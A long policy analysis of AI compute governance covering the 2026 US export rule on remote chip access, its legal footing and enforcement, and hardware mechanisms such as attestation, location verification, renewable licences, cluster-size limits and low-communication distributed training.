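BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

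BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it express power over cloud access to controlled technology, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and they consider it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. The rule's origin also suggests disagreement inside the government. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

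BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It can argue that it is regulating the use of a chip rather than the sale of a service, since end-use controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. This argument is fairly strong for a new shipment but weaker for a chip that has been in the same rack for two years and is now used by a different customer. The case for the 90-day deadline looks weaker still, because WilmerHale can't find a specific prohibition in the rule that those licences would exempt an operator from.

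An operator may struggle to get a court to decide whether BIS has the authority to impose the rule. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute BIS relies on, from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it, then argue in its defence that BIS lacked the authority. Few companies that depend on American chips would want to do that, so the rule may work for some time even if its legal basis is doubtful.

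BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal before November 2026. On its reading, the 2023 restriction on sending chips abroad "for an entity" in China applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two controls overlap only partly. Renting a Chinese company 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s stays under the new limit but breaches the older control as BIS reads it. Renting the company 1,000 of a data centre's 20,000 H100s exceeds the new limit, but the older control doesn't apply.

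BIS says that companies that broke the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's statements about past deployments as significant but contestable. Cloud companies had good reason to rely on the earlier opinions, so heavy penalties would be hard to justify for rentals they had disclosed at the time. BIS would have a better case against a company that had hidden its customer's identity.

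### Evidence on enforcement

The older ban on shipping chips to China shows how difficult enforcement abroad can be. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, but the wide range shows how uncertain the true number is. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

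Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million and servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

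Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company now on the Entity List, is a more complicated case because the allegations cover both smuggling and remote use. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke rules that had existed for years. If its subsidiary only ran chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, this may have been lawful at the time, based on the earlier opinions, though BIS would probably disagree if Alibaba used most of a data centre.

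The US government blacklisted Megaspeed about 13 months after that report. In that time, 20,000 H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Investigators need time to establish who owns a company and where its chips are, especially abroad. In 2025, BIS reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

The new rule partly compensates by making suppliers collect the evidence, and violations can have serious consequences. Civil penalties under US export law can reach twice the value of a transaction. For 758 H100s, that could be about $45 million if officials counted the full price of the chips. The maximum penalty for a breach of California's AI law is $1 million. BIS can also blacklist the operator, and it has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

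None of these measures switches off the chips, so a blacklisted data centre can finish a training run already under way. A foreign operator with no American assets may also have little to fear from a fine. The United States could ask the host country to intervene, and Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chips suggests that such pressure can work. Other proposals, including Nvidia's verification software and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, aim to have chips report their location.

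Chinese developers can also use chips that the rule doesn't cover. Chips that Chinese companies design and make at home are largely outside American control, although the rule tightens the conditions under which foreign foundries can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. According to the National Law Review, the rule also doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent 20,000 H100s in Virginia without the licence that a Malaysian operator would need for 758 of them.

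### What a licence for safe training would need

The November 2026 rule regulates who uses computing power, not how safely they train models. Without a licence under section 744.24, a French developer that takes no safety precautions can rent 200,000 H100s in France, but a careful Chinese developer can't rent 758. BIS mentions dangers that also worry AI safety researchers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but its concern is what hostile states might do with a model. It doesn't consider whether the developer has tested the model or can control it.

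The table compares the rule with a licence meant to enforce safety conditions on large training runs.

| | November 2026 rule | Licence for safe training |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those from China and other listed countries | Any developer planning a large run |
| Data centres covered | Foreign ones | Foreign and domestic ones |
| Quantity measured | Computing power available at one time, in TPP | Operations used to train a model, in FLOP |
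| What officials assess | The customer, its owners and the risk to national security | The developer's plans for testing, security and control of the model |
| Evidence after approval | Customer records | Records of the run, with inspections |
| Response to a breach | Penalties, blacklisting, refusal of further chips | The same, plus an order to stop the run within days |

The United States could not create such a licence through export control alone, because an American company training on chips at home isn't exporting anything. Congress would have to pass a separate law for domestic training runs. BIS could add safety conditions to the licences it already issues for Malaysia or the Gulf, but foreign developers would then have to meet requirements that their American competitors didn't. Their governments would probably see the conditions as trade policy and have less reason to help enforce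 them.

Some parts of the rule would still be useful to a safety regulator. It could use TPP to decide which customers to question, but would need a far higher limit. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or roughly 500 million TPP, more than 40 times the present limit. The regulator would have to set the limit somewhat below that to catch slower runs and 8-bit training. Counting linked data centres together would make it harder to hide a run by splitting it between sites.

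The export rules for operators that don't answer could apply to training permits almost unchanged. If an operator gave one customer 32,000 H100s and couldn't establish whether the customer had a training permit, the regulator could presume that it didn't. The regulator could also keep the notice to buyers, which would tell everyone who acquired a large number of chips that a run above the threshold needed a permit, even years after delivery. The regulator would then need a quick way to stop a run on chips it couldn't physically reach, which BIS doesn't have now.

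## Controls built into chips: identity, location, licences and shutdown

A chip designer could build some of the missing control into the hardware. Attestation proves a chip's identity and which firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) it is running. Location verification puts an upper bound on how far away the chip is. A renewable licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it stops or slows down, and remote disabling stops it on command. Companies already use attestation, and researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Renewable licences and remote disabling for AI chips exist mostly as designs.

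| Function | Input | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A random number from the verifier | The chip's signature, and its firmware against the expected version | Pass or fail |
| Location verification | A random number from a server at a known place | The chip's signature and the time it took to reply | A maximum distance from the server |
| Renewable licence | A signed licence for one chip, with an allowance of use | The signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence is new | Permission to run until the allowance runs out |
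| Remote disabling | A signed command for one chip | The signature and whether the command is new | A stopped or slowed chip |

### Attestation

The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures that only the chip can make with its secret key. To test a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, signs it together with the number and returns the result. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier then traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

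Nvidia runs a service that makes this comparison, using reference values it produces when it builds the firmware. Other companies can also check the evidence, but they rely partly on Nvidia. Intel's verifier, for example, runs locally but depends on Nvidia for the reference values and for confirmation that a certificate is valid. To check the evidence without Nvidia, a regulator would need its own source for both.

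Attestation would help a regulator count chips. Each chip has its own key, so 20,000 different valid signatures mean that the operator has at least 20,000 chips, though it could have another 10,000 that it hasn't declared. A valid signature also doesn't show where a chip is, who is renting it or what it is computing. A genuine chip with approved firmware can be used to train a frontier model or to rank videos, and its signature is valid either way.

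### Location verification

The time a chip takes to reply shows roughly where it could be. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, and it has to go to the chip and back:

**distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds places the chip within 200 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, and the network and the chip both add delays. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer as long as the secret key stays inside the chip. If a verifier suspects a radio or laser link through air, it should use the speed of those signals, almost 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 300 km.

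For export control, the verifier often needs to know only which country a chip is in. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or mainland China, because both are more than 1,500 km away and even a signal travelling at the speed of light would take longer to get there and back. Satellite navigation would be less reliable because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake.

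Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) takes the figure from another news report. A 20-mile margin is too coarse to distinguish a data centre in northern Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor, or to tell neighbouring buildings apart.

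Accuracy also depends on having a trusted server nearby. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It thinks the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers, according to Transformer, so the system may need less new equipment than the institute estimates.

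A bigger problem is that some chips won't respond. A chip may be in a warehouse, broken, held by a smuggler, or part of a cluster that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A regulator could require every chip to respond at fixed intervals and send inspectors when some don't. A short interval would cast suspicion on many honest owners, but a long one would leave time for a training run. If the rule allowed two weeks without a response, 220,000 H100s could exceed 10^26 FLOP before any response was overdue.

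A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor for Alibaba, as press reports allege, the chips would all have passed a check that they were in Malaysia. For a rule on training compute, location mainly shows which government has authority over a cluster and where that government should send inspectors.

### Renewable licences

Expiring licences partly solve the problem of chips that don't report, because a chip stops or slows down if nobody renews its licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "offline licensing". The operator can carry the licence to the machine as a file, so the cluster doesn't need an internet connection.

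James Petrie, a compute security researcher, proposed a licensing design in 2024 that might need only a firmware update. The regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the firmware checks it before letting the chip run at full speed. The design relies on three security features that public documents suggest the H100 already has. Firmware verification stops the owner from installing firmware without the licence check, and rollback protection stops them from returning to an older version that lacked it. Secure memory preserves the record of the chip's usage when the power is off. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access could defeat the design, but he thought this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

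The update would first have to reach the chips, and an owner could refuse it unless a law required it or it came with something else the owner needed. Adding the licence check to new chips is easier because the designer can install it before shipping them.

The regulator must also decide how much computing each licence allows. If each H100 were allowed 5 × 10^20 operations, its licence would last about two weeks at 40% utilisation. A cluster of 20,000 chips could do 10^25 operations before renewal, but a cluster of 220,000 could do 1.1 × 10^26, enough to finish a training run above the American states' threshold. To hold the larger cluster to 10^25 operations between renewals, the regulator would have to renew each licence about every 32 hours. Software could easily handle that many renewals, but a failure at the regulator's end would stop innocent customers' work within a day or two. Slowing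 chips down when their licences expire would do less damage than stopping them.

A company can also use an allowance for either training or inference. It could get licences for 220,000 chips to serve its users and then train a model on them. It would have to lie to the regulator about its plans, but the chips would keep working, so the regulator would still need the customer checks and workload measurements that cloud providers can supply.

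Petrie later proposed putting the licence check into the chip's circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the design as thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks licences and can switch off logic that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. However, the blocks are physically exposed across the chip's surface, with no single enclosure to protect them.

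### Remote disabling

A shutdown command can stop a chip much sooner than an expiring licence can, but only if the chip receives it. An operator that expects a shutdown order can cut the outside connection and continue training on the data it has on site. The regulator can't tell whether a chip has been disabled or just disconnected, because it receives no signal in either case. If chips sent a signed confirmation before shutting down, the regulator would know that those chips had received the order and been disabled.

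Licences and shutdown commands work best together. The regulator could send a command to stop a connected cluster within seconds, and rely on licences expiring to stop chips that the command can't reach. It might not have to disable every chip, because the chips in a large training run depend on each other's results, and losing a few usually interrupts the whole job. But the operator could restart from its last checkpoint on the remaining chips, so disabling a few would only gain time.

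Other industries already disable equipment at a distance. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it turned up in Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't use it because it had been locked remotely. They could still sell it for parts, and were reportedly looking for help bypassing the lock. Smugglers of AI chips would also want to bypass such locks, and would probably have more money to spend on doing so.

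Nvidia denies that its chips have a built-in function for disabling them. If that is true, a lessor or lender with the legal right to disable chips after a default would have to do it through the servers, the network or the power supply.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor, the "guarantee processor", would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure designed to resist tampering. It would monitor every instruction and piece of data going to and from the chip, and could stop work that broke a rule. The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties could change the rules after the chip was sold.

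The guarantee processors could keep a running total of the operations used to train a model, without counting the same work twice. This would help with a developer that moves a partly trained model between cloud providers, staying below the threshold at each. If a signed total travelled with the model, the guarantee processors at the last provider could stop the run when the total reached the threshold. This would work only if all the providers used chips with the same system, and if those chips would not continue training a model without a valid record.

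All of the AI chip's traffic would have to pass through the extra processor, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip. Ansari also notes that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of separate blocks but creates a single point of failure. A cheaper alternative is to adapt the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them to find faults. They might be good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative providers, while enclosed guarantee processors might be used for international agreements where the parties trust each other less.

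### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari classifies 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud billing records are currently deployable, while customer checks are near-term because providers would have to coordinate. Counting operations on the chip requires research and development, which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, along with cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

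Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore be ready between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Crowell & Moring cite projections of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, so built-in metering would probably arrive too late for most of them. But Petrie thought that chips with the right features might support his firmware design within a year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that location verification could take as little as six months.

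These estimates differ partly because they assume different opponents. A firmware check may be enough for a company that has a reputation and a large fixed site to lose, but not for a government with its own chip laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Ansari proposes a more attainable standard, tamper evidence, under which an attacker could break the protection but couldn't hide the damage from an inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear material for the same purpose. Tamper evidence needs inspectors, however, and a 13-day training run could finish before they found a broken seal.

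### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia already sells chips that can attest, and it offers a free service that uses this function. Nvidia presented the service, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional way for companies to monitor the health of their GPUs. The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent collects the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors, as well as data on the server's other processors, disks, network and drivers. It normally sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can also save them to local files. The agent is open source, so customers can check what it sends. It can't change settings or stop a chip.

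Fleet Intelligence checks the firmware of supported chips every day, or when the customer asks. It monitors three generations of Nvidia chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but Nvidia supports attestation only on the newer two. The H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million smuggling case, are Hopper chips, so the service can't verify them cryptographically. The demonstration of location verification on H100s suggests the limit is in the service rather than the hardware.

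It is less clear how the service establishes a location. Version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells customers to assign their machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre, state or country. A zone is therefore the customer's own label, which a smuggler could leave unchanged after moving the server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a method less dependent on the customer, which estimates location from the chips' readings and network delays. Nvidia also told Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

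On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. It had reportedly already required this of companies in Southeast Asia seeking to become official cloud partners. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, less than half the number in Colossus 1. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

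Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement, listed the chips covered or said what happens to an operator that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. If the requirement extends to Hopper chips, Nvidia will need to add attestation for them or rely on weaker evidence.

The agent's readings could also help enforce a training threshold, because they show how many chips were running and for how long. However, "utilisation" in such readings often means the share of time a chip was busy, rather than the share of its peak speed it achieved. Nvidia says the firmware evidence is signed but does not say the readings are, and the readings pass through a server the customer controls. The service keeps data for 365 days by default. Megaspeed was blacklisted about 13 months after the first major press report, so the service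 would have deleted the earliest records by then.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require verification of the location of exported chips. The original version set a deadline of 180 days after enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

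The bill's definition also covers software and physical security, including "periodic on-site audits", so the control doesn't have to be in the chip. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, says in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose audits alone. Rehman argues that audits should come at random or at very short notice, since an operator that knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The bill allows this but doesn't require it. Infobae, citing findings from MIT Technology Review and the Georgetown centre, reports that signals from the chip would be the cheapest option and the hardest to evade.

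The Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence authorisation by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final package with few changes. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for about half a century. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the committee's deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

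The Act would let officials discover that a chip had gone missing but not disable it. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster's plan comes much closer to what enforcing a training rule would require, but chips would have to repeat the check during long training runs, and the law would have to cover chips inside the United States.

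### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors (hidden ways round a system's security) and no kill switches. It repeated the denial when it introduced the monitoring service that December. It also argued that back doors and kill switches would be dangerous in any chip, whoever controlled them.

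Nvidia's example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would have held keys that let officials decrypt the calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to defeat the government's access, and the scheme was abandoned within a few years. A flaw in a licensing system could similarly let the people it targeted evade it, while honest customers still bore the burden.

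Supporters of location verification reply that it needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. Transformer notes that timing a signed reply gives only an approximate location and doesn't expose the data on the chip. These points answer much of the objection to tracking, and Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds makes that objection harder for the company to maintain. But they don't support renewable licences or remote disabling, which would give someone other than the owner the power to stop the chip.

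The damage a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on the design. A thief with the key for shutdown commands could stop many chips at once, while one with the key for licences could let unauthorised chips run but couldn't cancel allowances that other chips had already received. Licences are therefore safer against sabotage, as long as the regulator can restore its renewal service before they expire. Chip companies already guard keys for signing firmware, and a thief with one of those could presumably do serious damage today. Adding a licence check would increase this existing risk, and the designer would have to show that the increase was small.

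A government could also misuse this power even if the chips had no security flaws. The United States might threaten to withhold licence renewals from a foreign data centre during a trade dispute, and the owner would have no technical means of keeping the chips running. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms could increase government surveillance and expose trade secrets, and they call for limits on who may see the information collected and how they may use it. Those limits would be more convincing if no single government or company held all the signing keys.

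In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, questioned whether chip tracking would work, calling the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. But the company has since promised to make foreign neoclouds verify the location of their chips, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that verification is infeasible.

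Lost sales are a more plausible worry, because foreign buyers who distrust American controls may turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Transformer, however, described Huawei in 2025 as still far behind in quality and scale. O'Gara and colleagues reply that verification could increase sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ban exports to a whole region. One American reseller with a base in Malaysia seems to agree. Its head of sales told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval.

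Buyers would have more reason to avoid a chip that someone else can switch off than one that only reports its location. If a licence requirement applied only to Nvidia, buyers could choose AMD's chips or rent Google's instead. To enforce a training threshold, a law would have to cover every designer of advanced chips, including those, such as Google, that train models on their own chips.

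## How reconfigurable hardware limits enforcement

A regulator that approves a cluster usually approves a description of it, covering the number and type of chips, how they are connected and their stated purpose. The owner can change much of this afterwards. Reconfigurable hardware is equipment whose function can be changed after delivery by altering the chip's circuits, its firmware, the network between chips or the work assigned to it.

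Chips with rewirable circuits matter least for enforcement because they are too slow and expensive for frontier training. Firmware matters more because one change can lift a restriction on thousands of chips. Changes to how chips are networked and what they run are the hardest to police because operators regroup chips and assign them new jobs every day for ordinary business reasons.

### Chips with rewirable circuits

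A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can rewire after manufacture. It contains many tiny memories, each of which imitates a logic circuit by storing the output for every combination of inputs. A memory with two inputs stores four outputs. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the memory outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the owner changes them to 0, 1, 1 and 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Programmable switches connect the memories, and a single file sets both the memories and the switches.

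In Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI*, the researcher Aman Arora compares an FPGA to a giant breadboard, the board on which engineers plug components together. A GPU fetches and decodes instructions one after another, but an FPGA has the task built into its wiring. FPGAs therefore suit jobs that need one quick answer, such as monitoring a patient's glucose.

This flexibility takes up space and slows the chip down. In 2007 the engineers Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared the same circuits built on FPGAs and as fixed chips. The FPGA versions needed about 35 times the area for pure logic and ran three to four times slower. Newer FPGAs narrow the gap by including fixed multipliers, which the owner can't rewire.

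The table compares an H100 with the Alveo V80, an FPGA card that AMD released for data centres in 2024. The V80's speeds are generous estimates that assume all 10,848 of its multiplier blocks work a billion times a second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the H100 at $25,000.

| | Alveo V80 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | 22 (32-bit) or 65 (8-bit) | 1,000 (16-bit) or 2,000 (8-bit) |
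| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 0.8 | 3.35 |
| Price | About $9,500 | About $25,000 |
| Number needed for 10^26 operations in 145 days at 40% utilisation | 920,000 (32-bit) or 310,000 (8-bit) | 20,000 (16-bit) or 10,000 (8-bit) |
| Price of that many | $8.7 billion or $2.9 billion | $500 million or $250 million |

Even if each V80 drew only 100 watts, 920,000 of them would use 92 megawatts, compared with 14 megawatts for the H100s. FPGAs with fixed blocks for AI arithmetic are faster. Intel's Stratix 10 NX performs up to 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the run would still take about 140,000 of them.

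A developer with access to GPUs would not choose FPGAs for a frontier training run, so a regulator would gain little by registering them. Registration would also burden the makers of medical devices, spacecraft and defence systems, who use FPGAs because they can't easily replace hardware in the field. The FPGAs that some cloud companies use in network equipment deserve more attention. Because these can be reconfigured, an inspector can't assume that a network card still does what it did at the last visit, so the card should be able to attest which configuration it has loaded.

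### Restrictions in firmware

Firmware can add or restrict functions on a chip that is already installed. Intel sells processors with some features locked, and a customer can buy a licence later to unlock them. An official's record of what such a processor could do on delivery would soon be outdated.

Nvidia tried a restriction of this kind in February 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom. Its new gaming card, the RTX 3060, roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for gamers and sold other cards to miners. The chip, its firmware and its driver checked one another, so users couldn't simply replace one of them.

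Within weeks, a mistake by Nvidia lifted the limit on mining speed for some card owners. The company extended the limit to more cards in May 2021, but miners recovered part of the lost speed that year. In May 2022, about 15 months after the limit was introduced, a mining company announced that its software had restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

A restriction on AI chips might not fail as quickly. Thousands of people owned the gaming cards and could profit from removing the limit, whereas a few large companies own most AI chips and have more to lose if caught. The limiter also had to recognise mining, while a renewable licence can count all use without identifying the work. But Nvidia's mistake shows that a restriction depends on everything its designer releases, including test software. A regulator should expect to repair firmware controls repeatedly, and shouldn't rely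 on them alone for a chip that will stay in use for six years.

Contract terms have not kept gaming chips in their intended market either. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of these chips and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

### Regrouping chips through the network

During training, chips work on different batches of data and must keep combining their results. They exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Suppose two groups of chips each train a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. After each batch, each group has to send a proposed change for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A link of 400 gigabits per second, common in data centres, would carry this in four seconds. A home connection of 100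 megabits per second would take more than four hours.

A regulator might try to limit how many chips can communicate quickly, but this is difficult because modern clusters are built to be regrouped. In 2023 Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google described a machine with 4,096 of the company's own AI chips, the TPU v4. The chips sit in 64 blocks of 64, and optical fibres connect the blocks through 48 switches. Tiny mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fibre to another and can form new connections within milliseconds. Google uses this to avoid broken equipment and to give each job a suitable layout. The optical parts made up less than 5% of the machine's cost.

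An operator can run the same machine as 64 small clusters or one large one without moving a cable. If a permit depends on cluster size, that size should include every chip the switches could join, not just those joined on the day of the inspection. The US export rule similarly counts linked data centres together.

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed building the limit into the chips. In their "fixed set", each chip communicates at full speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance, called a pod, and very slowly with anything outside it. Ansari mentions a related proposal to limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which chips check each other's cryptographic identity before exchanging data and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed to connect.

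Chips break too often for a group of them to stay unchanged. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 would have about ten failures a day, and someone would have to authorise many of the replacements securely. In addition, network cards and switches only have information about the devices next to them, so no single component can measure the whole cluster. Encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling the keys might solve this, but the H100 lacks the hardware to encrypt traffic on its fastest links. Tampering with a few devices might also be enough to connect two pods, whereas defeating licences would require tampering with every chip.

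Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative and finds no published analysis of a speed cap that would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

### DeepSeek's training on slower links

The United States once restricted chips partly by the speed of their links. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800 for Chinese customers, which had about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on the whole cluster.

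The run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Rahman. Each chip therefore did about 330 trillion useful operations per second, a third of the H100's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Its engineers arranged the calculations so that chips exchanged data while computing, and reserved part of each chip for communication. The slower links made more work for DeepSeek's engineers but didn't prevent the run.

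The US had already dropped the link-speed test when DeepSeek published these results in December 2024. Since October 2023, its rules have relied mainly on total processing performance, which brought the H800 under export controls.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about the fixed set. The H800's links were still 400 times as fast as 1 gigabyte per second, and the restriction applied only to links inside a server, not to the network between servers. The run also used only about one-thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP. Training across distant sites provides evidence on much slower connections.

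### Training across distant sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish a developer that spreads a run over several of its clusters from a community of volunteers who contribute their own machines. Both need to exchange less data than ordinary training does. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then send only the overall change:

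**data exchanged ≈ size of one update × number of training steps ÷ steps between exchanges**

A site that exchanges updates every 24 steps therefore sends about a twenty-fourth as much data. Compression can reduce this much further.

The disadvantage is that the copies diverge between exchanges, and if two copies improve in different ways, their average may be worse than either. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this loss of quality to less frequent communication, but also cites research in which performance scaled predictably with model size and could match or beat ordinary training on the same compute budget. The evidence in 2025 came mostly from scores during training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers had rarely tested how the models performed on tasks after fine-tuning.

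Results from 2026 fill part of that gap:

| Run | Model size | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's controlled tests | Up to 9 billion parameters | About 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training | Similar scores on text and image tasks |
| Google's run across four US regions | 12 billion parameters | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods |
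| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion parameters | The internet | Quality similar to Llama 2 70B, Meta's model of 2023 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the controlled tests, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the run across four regions. A limit of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second would not have prevented that run, because the connections between regions were slower than that.

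Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to Rahman, who calls it the largest published run of this type. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the connections between them caused little delay. But the run used only about 1/200 of the operations set as the threshold in California and New York.

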